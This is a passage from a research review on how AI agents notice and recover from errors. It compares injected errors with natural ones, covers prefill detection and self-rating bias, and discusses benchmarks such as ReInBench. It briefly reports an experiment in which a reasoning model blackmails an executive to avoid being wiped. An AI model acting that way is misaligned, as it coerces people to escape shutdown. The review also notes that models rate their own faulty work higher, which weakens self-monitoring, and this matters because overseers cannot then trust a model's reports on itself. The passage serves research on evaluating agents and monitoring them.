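| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | The same turn as the rating | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | An earlier turn of the rater's | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order in a fresh context, but 8 to 11 in 100 when the patch was in its own turn, mainly because it rated its faulty patches higher. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such loss of accuracy when rating GPT-5's patches, even though they appeared in Claude's turn.

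The last comparison changes both the rater and whether the rater wrote the patch, so Claude Sonnet 4 might just be a steadier judge. However, Khullar and colleagues also tried other pairs of models, and the inflation was largest when a model rated its own patches. Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. In a related test on insecure patches, this information typically moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The models may have been responding to something familiar in their own text.

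These results count against a simple version of the shared-belief argument. In a fresh context, GPT-5 could tell its faulty patches from its working ones almost perfectly, so whatever led it to write the faulty ones didn't stop it from judging them. Its AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model judging code it had failed to get right, and a replication would be useful. The model had trouble when the patch was its own and also appeared in its own turn. Tsui's main experiment couldn't test this combination because it used only supplied errors.

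GPT-5 is also a reasoning model. Tsui found that reasoning models had almost no blind spot for supplied errors, but evidently they don't always judge their own work as well as they judge the same work when it is supplied to them. The tasks differed, though, because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, while Tsui's models had to correct themselves without being asked. Neither experiment involved a long run in which an agent acts on its mistake and sees the consequences.

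Khullar and colleagues conclude that developers who use a model to monitor its own actions can overestimate how well it performs if they test it only on other models' actions. On a fixed set of such actions, the monitor would have scored an AUROC of 0.99, compared with about 0.9 on its own. Tests with injected errors could likewise overstate how well an agent notices its own errors.

### Models trained to notice injected errors

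Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of error more directly, using the models they had trained on injected multiplication and Sudoku errors. In the training data, each error was followed by a set phrase admitting the mistake, then by the correct step. For the test, they cut solutions off just after the first error and let the model continue. They counted an error as *recognised* if the model wrote the phrase in the next step, and as *corrected* if the step after that was right.

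Recognition usually fell sharply when the error came from a model instead of the injection program. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3's recognition rate fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen2.5 did best on multiplication, where its recognition rate fell from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate still fell from 99% to 40%.

This happened even on multiplication, where the injection program covered nearly all of the natural errors, so their wording was familiar. But the program placed errors at random steps, whereas a model's own errors occur at the steps that are hard for it. The invented airline pages show how this difference in placement alone could produce a large gap.

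Other details also fit the shared-belief argument. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step in a quarter of cases. Difficulty in checking for errors can't explain the problem, because recognition also fell in Sudoku, where it's much easier to see that a digit breaks a rule than to find the right digit. Sampling at higher temperatures made little difference for most of the models.

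Still, these numbers don't apply directly to agents in general. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had practised on the injection program's errors, which made injected errors easier for them to notice than they would be for an ordinary agent. The natural errors also came from a sibling model, not from the models being tested. The experiment shows that learning to notice injected errors may not carry over to natural ones, but it is weaker evidence about models without that training.

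### Inserted and natural bugs in code review

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They tested it both on bugs that paid programmers had inserted into ChatGPT's code and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself.

The natural bugs were ones that a human reviewer had already caught, so they tended to be easy for people to spot. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe. The programmers who inserted them could consult an AI critic while they worked, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably subtler. The two sets differ in difficulty because of how people chose them, so a difference in detection rates wouldn't show that inserted bugs are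 inherently easier or harder to notice.

The reported preferences are also hard to compare. On inserted bugs, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues report a 63% preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. Whichever is right, preferences also reflect false alarms and petty complaints, and human reviewers would probably do relatively well on natural bugs because other reviewers had already found them.

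CriticGPT was also reviewing another model's answers, although it and the version of ChatGPT used in the study started from the same checkpoint. The project is more useful for showing why researchers insert errors. When reviewers know which bug is in the code, they can easily tell whether a critique has caught it. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and that training on such code produced worse critics.

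### Matching the difficulty

Few studies compare how well models notice natural and synthetic errors of matched difficulty. The experiments by Wu and colleagues come closest among those described here, but the errors in them are matched much better on wording than on the steps at which they occur.

Natural errors are hard to use in a controlled comparison because a model's own solution may contain several related errors, and it may go wrong in one format but not in another. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, used injected errors to show the same kind of error in six formats, with exactly one error in each faulty solution.

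A fair comparison of natural and injected errors also has to give the model the same instructions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often language models spotted flaws introduced into chains of reasoning. The models caught 31% of omitted steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, and they wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains with either prompt. With a more specific prompt, they caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged 50% of sound chains. If one researcher tested natural errors with the general prompt and another tested injected errors with the list, the prompts alone could create a gap of 48 points.

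Researchers could match difficulty by having several other models look for each error in a fresh context. They could then pair each natural error with an injected one that these models caught equally often, and give both to the model that made the natural error. They would also have to include error-free histories to count false alarms. If the model still noticed its own errors less often, the gap couldn't be due to those errors being harder for every model, and a weakness specific to that model would be more likely.

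## How models react to text they did not write

An agent may react differently to an injected error than to a natural one, even when both are equally hard to spot, because the injected error may not fit the text around it. Suppose an experimenter writes the misplaced "Seattle" into the flight-booking agent's history. The wording may differ from the agent's usual wording, or the agent might almost never take that action at that point. The earlier reasoning may also not lead up to the mistake, whereas an agent that really confused the two boxes would probably have described the form wrongly first.

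A model might discard injected text that doesn't fit, which would make it look good at recovery. It might instead continue from that text as if the model had written it, which would make it look bad at recovery.

### Inserted and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested whether a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning affects its behaviour as much as a sentence the model would have written there. In their main scenario, a reasoning model handles a company's email. The emails show that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, and the model sometimes blackmails him. A similar scenario tests for whistleblowing.

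The researchers inserted short sentences that might change the model's course, such as "Not sure." or "But is that ethical?" They compared three kinds of off-policy sentences (handwritten, from another model, and from another run of the same model) with sentences resampled at the point of insertion. They used embeddings to keep only the resampled sentences that were close to the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five points in each chain of thought that most influenced the outcome. Insertions at random points gave similar results.

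The three kinds of off-policy sentence hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the behaviour.

The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. They recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. They did the same with problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions:

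| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
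| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them. Most of the difference comes from sentences that models acknowledged without changing their plans (21.1% of resampled sentences against 10.7% of handwritten ones). These small local differences don't explain the large gap in outcomes. Macar and colleagues observed that models often quickly overwrote off-policy sentences, so perhaps many of the plan changes didn't last.

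In mathematics the order reversed, and models ignored resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. However, resampled sentences had the highest average score for local effect (3.84 out of 5, against 3.49 for handwritten ones), so the two local measures gave conflicting results.

Low probability alone may not explain why off-policy sentences had so little effect. When a language-model agent chose sentences using the tested model's log-probabilities, they still had less effect than resampled ones. But the chosen sentences may have been less probable than the resampled ones, so low probability could still explain the difference.

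The inserted sentences expressed doubts, questions or alternatives, not mistakes. A model that ignores a doubt continues with its existing plan, so we can infer little from this about whether it would ignore a wrong step.

A separate experiment by Macar and colleagues comes closer to real mistakes. They gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and it didn't immediately backtrack. The model continued flawed reasoning from another context as if it were its own, although the researchers had chosen questions on which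 it was easily misled.

### Telling prefilled turns from one's own

Some models can tell that someone has tampered with their turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each of eight models every question in seven wordings and kept the questions on which its choice never changed. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. As controls, they used text arguing for the model's preferred option and the model's own unaltered responses.

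Wang and colleagues measured *resistance*, which is how often the model's final position departed from the inserted text, and *detection*, which is how often the model, when asked afterwards, answered that some of its earlier text wasn't its own. Because a model could score perfectly on detection by always giving that answer, they report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of tampered responses that the model flags and the share of untampered responses that it accepts. A model that guessed would score 50%.

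Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 35% of the prefilled reasoning that argued against its preference and none of its own responses, for a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Its accuracy on other kinds of prefill was as low as 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also detected prefills better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything.

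The models had to answer the detection question immediately. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on prefilled reasoning rose to 96%. But much of this may be an artefact of the prefilling method. The researchers couldn't prefill the model's hidden reasoning, so they opened a visible reasoning block in its answer, which the model rarely does by itself for casual questions. According to a judge model, 97% of its explanations for flagging the prefilled reasoning cited an unusual format or structure.

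Whether the model detected inserted text was almost unrelated to whether it resisted it. When its reasoning was prefilled, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, but in about half of these it didn't flag the text as foreign. When the start of its answer was prefilled, in 28% of cases it went along with the inserted position and then flagged the tampering.

To find out which features of the text affected detection, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the prefills in their own style without changing the argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rewriting made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate from 10% to 34%.

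Style had little effect on resistance. Models resisted mainly when the text contradicted their preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4 across all eight models. A model may therefore reverse an injected error because the error goes against its usual behaviour, without showing any sign of recognising that it did not write the text.

When models judged whether records of agent runs were their own, they relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding runs from other models' runs but close to chance on chat transcripts, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost every coding run as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the software that reloaded GPT-5.2's messages had added hidden tags to them, and removing the tags changed the results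 substantially.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. This could matter for recovery experiments, because a history with a mistake in it looks like part of a failed run. A model with this bias might deny making its own mistakes as often as it denies making injected ones.

Models rarely mention that a turn attributed to them was written by someone else unless they are asked. Wang and colleagues showed 14 models public conversations in which some of the assistant's turns had been replaced. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 was best at identifying the replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the models only had to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced turn, and they almost never did. Instructions can change how a model responds to such text. In the preference tests, a general warning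 about prefills raised Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to them by 17 to 45 percentage points, so an agent whose prompt mentions tampering may seem better at recovering from injected errors than it otherwise would.

### Reactions that models don't report

A model could also react to foreign text without mentioning it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the *entropy* of a model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next:

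$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 0 if one token has probability 1, and $\log n$ if $n$ tokens each have probability $1/n$.

Five chat models answered the same 20 questions. Each model then processed all five sets of answers in its own turn of the chat, and every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were that one model wrote more predictable text, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on the other models' answers was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which hasn't had chat training, showed no gap.

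Part of the effect seems to come from *surprise*, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. When G. and Lindsey altered Llama-3.1-70B's activations to resemble those that follow a more surprising token, the entropy of its next prediction rose. An injected error made of improbable words might therefore leave a model less certain how to continue, which could make a correction more likely.

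Another experiment tested how a model reacts to text it had not prepared to write. When asked to think of a food and explain why it's interesting, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B names the same food in most runs, so a prefill that begins "Haggis is" usually conflicts with its choice. In all eight subject areas, the model's entropy was higher after such a prefill than after the same words when the prompt had asked for that specific topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern. If the chat model's result also holds for mistakes, a resampled error will usually agree with what the model was about to do, while an inserted one may not.

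The chat model could also report prefills explicitly. G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked whether there was one. In five subject areas, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% when there was a prefill. However, they had chosen these areas because short prefills reliably triggered detection there, so the figures don't show how accurate the model is in general.

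They then replaced the model's internal representation of the vague request with that of a specific one, such as describing haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it just before the verdict, and its effect didn't pass through the representations of surprise or entropy. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with its intended topic only when it has to give a verdict, while the entropy changes without any question about authorship. These tests used simple prompts and older models, and none involved an agent or a mistake.

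### Corrupted chains of thought

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did insert mistakes. They took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models and altered them at points 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through. At each point they tried seven changes:

- a correct next step written by another model
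- a paraphrase of the whole chain so far
- random characters scattered through the latest step
- a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the latest step
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical statement
- the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic

The model that wrote the chain then continued it eight times. The researchers counted the answer as surviving if at least five continuations were correct.

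After most changes to their reasoning, most models still gave the right answer nearly every time. Early changes reduced accuracy more than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. On logic problems with a wrong step inserted 30% of the way through, it gave the right answer in 63.4% of continuations, compared with 94.2% to 99.8% for the other eight models. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, the smallest model's accuracy was 45.6% and the others' was 84.9% to 99.1%.

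These rates are high partly because the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved. Some of the inserted steps may also have been correct. In one of the paper's examples, a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it is 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly incorrect step restates this condition correctly. If many of the inserted steps were like this one, the survival rates overstate how well models recover from mistakes.

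The researchers also tested whether it matters which model wrote the earlier reasoning. They let one model begin a chain, altered it at 30%, and had the same model or a different one continue. These are the shares of answers that survived:

| Chain continued by | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
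| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The result varied by about three points at most depending on which model wrote the earlier reasoning, and by about 30 points depending on which model continued it. The two larger models did best when continuing their own reasoning, but the smallest did slightly better when continuing the other models' reasoning. Another model's reasoning seems to do little harm by itself on problems that the continuing model can solve.

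Models did react to the inserted text, though. In unaltered chains, 15.3% of sentences cast doubt on the reasoning before them. This share rose immediately after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose a little even after a correct step from another model. In one example, a model wrote "Wait" after such a step, then checked the step and accepted it.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, made the models express less doubt. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt than the originals, and the models continued in the same assertive style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Fewer answers survived paraphrasing than any other change, although most still did. GPT-5.1 judged 92% to 98% of the sampled paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so lost content probably explains only part of the drop. An experimenter who writes an error in confident prose may likewise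 remove the doubt that would have led the model to check it.

### Which way the bias runs

Suppose an agent corrects 40% of its own mistakes. If it drops a quarter of injected mistakes because they look out of place, and treats the rest like its own, its measured recovery rate is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.4$, or 55%. If it instead accepts that quarter without checking and continues, the measured rate is $0.75 \times 0.4$, or 30%.

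For reasoning models working on problems they can solve, the evidence suggests that injected errors give too high a recovery rate. Text that breaks with the preceding reasoning tends to trigger doubt, and the model usually still reaches the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual answer in the preference tests.

In both experiments, the model had reliable behaviour to fall back on, either a stable preference or the ability to solve the problem. An agent's own mistakes are more likely where its usual behaviour is wrong, so returning to that behaviour could repeat the mistake. Injected errors could therefore be easier to recover from, even for a model that can't recognise text it didn't write. The four models that almost never detected prefills still resisted a prefill more often when it contradicted the model's preference.

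The evidence that injected errors make the measured recovery rate too low comes mainly from fluent text that fits its surroundings, such as the paraphrased chains and the reasoning produced under a misleading hint. Models that answer without long reasoning may be most prone to this bias, since in Tsui's tests they left most of the errors inserted into their own turns uncorrected. None of these experiments compared injected errors with the same model's own errors at the same points, so they can't show how large either bias is.

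These results also provide little evidence about how models handle errors that have changed an environment. In about 40% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.5 resisted a prefill in the preference tests, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Giving the usual answer is enough when the task is to answer a question about games, but an agent that returned to its original plan without acknowledging the error would leave the mistaken "Seattle" in the destination field.

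## Counting errors and recoveries in unaltered runs

To estimate a recovery rate from unaltered runs, researchers mark where each error begins, where the agent recognises it and where it is resolved, then count the errors and recoveries. The estimate doesn't depend on how the agent reacts to inserted text, and mistakes occur as often as they do on the same tasks in ordinary use.

### Errors in desktop and web tasks

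Duan and colleagues used this method to build ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 runs that contain 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, agents based on three models worked on OSWorld's desktop tasks. In the other 273, an agent based on GPT-5 attempted website tasks.

Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, searched every run separately for errors and set a recovery criterion for each one. Three researchers then checked every label independently, although they could see the models' labels and explanations. Where the two models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and agreed on new labels. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the researchers agreed before discussion, so it's hard to judge how reproducible the labels are.

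The last column of this table follows from the other counts:

| Agent's model | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate | Unrecovered errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (OSWorld) | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (OSWorld) | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (OSWorld) | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 31 |
| All OSWorld runs | 986 | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% | 55 |
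| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but it made more errors and left slightly more unresolved per run. A user who cares about the state of their files might therefore prefer Kimi.

The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the model, the agent software, the tasks and the available evidence all differ. The web runs came without their original screenshots, so annotators had to confirm each recovery from the feedback on the agent's actions and from data about page elements. If a recovery left no trace in either source, they may have counted the error as unresolved.

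Recoveries were usually quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. These medians leave out errors that the agents never resolved. On OSWorld, 45% of errors were still unresolved when the run ended, and counting them would move the median into the slowest tenth of recoveries. On the web tasks, agents resolved fewer than half of their errors. Some unresolved errors may have occurred so late that the agent had little time to fix them.

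When agents visibly recognised an error, they typically did so about one step after it began. On OSWorld, 73.3% of the recoveries that followed such recognition were complete within two more steps. The 172 recoveries without visible recognition made up 23% of all recoveries on OSWorld and a third of those on the web tasks. A program that searched for phrases such as "I made a mistake" would have missed them.

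### Counting wrong steps

*ReflectPO* reports much lower recovery rates for Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. BFCL-v3 tests function calls over several turns of a conversation, and τ²-bench has the agent serve a simulated customer under a company's rules. GPT-5.6 Terra marked every step that contained a clear error and judged whether a later step corrected it. These are the averages over three rounds of judging:

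| Measure | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Wrong steps later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Runs with errors in which all were corrected | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The agent corrected a similar share of wrong steps on both benchmarks, but it rarely corrected every error in a τ²-bench run. We would expect this if τ²-bench runs contain more errors. An agent with an independent 17.5% chance of correcting each error would correct both errors in a two-error run only 3.1% of the time.

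ReInBench's rate of 54.8% and *ReflectPO*'s 18.7% measure different things, even setting aside the different models and tasks. Suppose an agent makes a slip in one run and fixes it, and in another run makes the same wrong call four times and never fixes it. Duan and colleagues would count two errors, because they treat repeated failed attempts as part of the same error, and the recovery rate would be 50%. A judge that counts each wrong step would find five errors, one of them corrected, for a rate of 20%.

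ReInBench's rule can also produce high recovery rates, because an error that returns after the agent has resolved it counts as a new error. If an agent wrongly enters "Seattle" in the destination field three times, moves it out the first two times, and submits the form with it there the third time, the agent counts as having recovered from two of three errors.

Annotators also need a rule for doubtful cases. *ReflectPO* instructed its judge to mark only clear errors and to accept a correction only if the run showed that it had worked. By contrast, *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, instructed annotators to label ambiguous steps as incorrect by default.

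### Working back from a failure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, with more than 63,000 steps in total. The runs came from seven models, each combined with three agent programs, and 1,184 of them failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and finalised its labels.

In each failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These came at median steps 7, about 12 and about 16, respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. At step 2 of one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without a message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error appeared until step 23.

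The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, which left little time for repair, though in 239 runs the gap was more than ten steps. However, Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if the agent didn't recover, so another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which included a recovery from at least one error. But we can't combine this figure with the failed runs to get a recovery rate, because the errors that the annotators marked in failed runs are by definition ones that the agent didn't fix. The same is true of the root causes that Hu and colleagues label. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agent failures, also defines a run's critical failure as the earliest one from which the agent doesn't recover. Such labels are useful for diagnosis, but not for measuring how often agents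 recover.

Hindsight also affects the comparison of how agents respond to visible signs of error. These signs appeared in similar shares of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one in 92% of those successful runs and only 37% of those failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. But they count only responses before the point of no return, which successful runs don't have. In a typical failed run, that point came before the first visible sign, so many of the failing agents had little or no chance to respond in time.

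### Missed errors and disputed labels

More than a quarter of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied showed no visible sign of error. Annotators can easily overlook errors like these, especially if the agent doesn't mention them. An agent that writes that it typed into the wrong field draws attention to its mistake, so annotators probably miss more unresolved errors than resolved ones, which would make the recovery rate too high. If the annotators of ReInBench overlooked 200 unresolved errors on OSWorld, the true rate would be 47.0% instead of 54.8%. Overlooking errors that agents fixed without comment would make the rate too low.

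Zhao and colleagues report high agreement between their two annotators, but the annotators may have agreed partly because both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6 and accepted the same suggestions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 for the causes of errors. For the timing of errors, it was at least 0.94 on a version that gives partial credit for near misses.

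Annotators who start from scratch agree much less about where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to find the first mistake in each of 57 coding-agent runs, of which 47 had failed and ten had succeeded. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 marked the same step in only 21 of the 57 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, which also helped to draft the labels for ReInBench, found a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, while a human annotator found a mistake in only one. Successful runs often contain errors, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong.

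The human annotator also found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, found none in 11. The agent had solved each of these tasks in at least two of eight attempts, so something probably went wrong in these runs that the annotators didn't see.

Shen and colleagues then tested the models' labels by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after the marked steps. At 64 of 95 marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. This is a reason not to treat a marked error as the cause of the failure, but it doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. An error may barely lower the chance of success if the agent nearly always repairs it, or if the agent nearly always makes it at that point, so that the chance was already low beforehand. With as few as 16 restarts on each side, the test could also miss a small drop.

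Researchers also have to discard runs they can't label consistently. Duan and colleagues dropped 56 of 360 runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 13 of 356 for Kimi K2.5. If the discarded runs were unusually muddled, the published rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be too high.

### Hard tasks and different errors

A hard task can both cause more errors and make them harder to fix. If one agent makes most of its errors on hard tasks and another on easy ones, their recovery rates will differ even if they are equally good at recovering on any given task.

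Duan and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing the three OSWorld models only on tasks where all of them made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors on these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%. The order didn't change, but Kimi's rate fell by 8 points and its gap to Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew from 5 points to nearly 12. So the measured differences between models depend partly on which tasks are included.

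Controlling for task difficulty can reverse a result. Earlier studies had often found that longer runs are more likely to fail. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, longer runs were less likely to fail. Longer runs had failed more often overall because hard tasks take longer and also cause more failures.

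Difficulty is also hard to measure without having many agents attempt each task. Twelve of the tasks that none of the 19 agents solved needed changes to ten lines or fewer, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. Researchers who adjusted for the size of the fix or for human time estimates would have treated these tasks as easy.

Task difficulty may also explain why agents in ReInBench completed the task slightly less often when they recovered from some but not all of their errors than when they recovered from none. An agent must make at least two errors to be in the first group, so that group probably contains more runs on hard tasks.

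Even on the same task, each model's recovery rate is measured on its own errors. For example, *ReflectPO* reports that training Qwen3-8B with a standard reinforcement learning method reduced its errors but left its recovery rates largely unchanged. The trained model may be no better at recovering, or it may have improved but stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to recover from, which would hide the improvement.

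### Whether one recovery helps with the next

Duan and colleagues also asked whether agents learn from their recoveries within a run. They paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where it was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where it was of a different type. They conclude that recovering from an error helps agents with later errors of the same type.

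The comparison doesn't establish this, because in every pair the agent had recovered from the earlier error. To see whether that recovery helped, we would need to know how often agents recover from an error when they haven't recovered from an earlier one. Some types of error are also harder to recover from than others, and this alone could produce the gap. For example, suppose an agent learns nothing during a run, makes equal numbers of misclicks and planning errors in random order, and recovers from 90% of misclicks and 30% of planning errors. Three-quarters of the errors it recovers from are then misclicks. If the next error is of the same type, it is usually another misclick, and the agent recovers in 75% of cases ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3$). If the next error is of the other type, it is usually a planning error, and the agent recovers in 45% of cases ($0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25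 \times 0.9$). These figures are almost the same as those in ReInBench.

The way Duan and colleagues count errors may add to the effect. A repeated mistake creates new pairs only if the agent keeps fixing it, because an unresolved error counts as one continuing event. Six quickly corrected misclicks in a run produce 15 pairs of the same type, while two produce only one.

Recovery times are no more conclusive. In 79.4% of same-type pairs where the agent recovered both times, the second recovery took no more steps than the first, compared with 52.5% of different-type pairs. But this measure counts ties in favour of learning, and ties are likely when most recoveries take only a few steps. If 59% of the same-type pairs were ties and the rest were evenly split between faster and slower second recoveries, the figure would still be about 79.4%.

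A causal test has to compare different continuations from the same situation. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares outcomes from the same state with and without a recovery operation that refreshes what the agent sees. It counts both the runs that succeed only with the refresh and those that succeed only without it. To test for learning within a run, researchers could restore the moment of the later error and let the agent continue with and without the earlier mistake and its repair in the history. Because this requires editing the history, the runs would no longer be unaltered.

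## Replaying the states that failed runs leave behind

Unaltered runs show how an agent handles its own errors, but not how two agents would handle the same error. To compare agents, researchers can restore the computer to the state that a failed run reached and let another agent continue from there. The error and the damage then come from a real run, though usually not one by the agent under test.

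### From a failed run to a test case

A replay experiment usually has six steps:

1. Run one or more agents on a set of tasks, record every action, and keep the runs that failed.
2. Choose a cut point, the step after which the tested agent will take over.
3. Restore the files, databases and screen as they were at the cut point, by repeating the recorded actions or loading a saved snapshot.
4. Decide whether the tested agent sees the full history, a summary or nothing.
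5. Check that the restored state matches the recorded one.
6. Let the agent continue, and judge the result.

The cut point determines how much the agent has to repair. Suppose a failed run of the flight task has 30 steps, and the agent typed "Seattle" into the destination field at step 8. If the experimenter cuts the run right after that step, the tested agent has one wrong field to fix. If the cut comes after step 30, the tested agent might have to deal with a reservation for the wrong city, several open tabs and a history that includes 22 steps taken as if the form were correct.

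A late cut can also put an agent in a situation it would seldom reach by itself. If an agent has a 50% chance of noticing a certain error at each step, it would take five more steps without noticing in only about 3% of cases. But every state taken from five steps after the error comes from a run that got that far without fixing it.

### What makes a replay unreliable

On a desktop, the same action can have a different effect when replayed, for example if a click arrives before a menu has opened. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Bang, Park and colleagues guarded against this in their method, RETRACE, by waiting ten seconds after each action for the screen to settle. They also replayed successful runs three times and kept only those that completed the task every time. On OSWorld, this left 1,921 of 2,733 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 227 of 1,277 for the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

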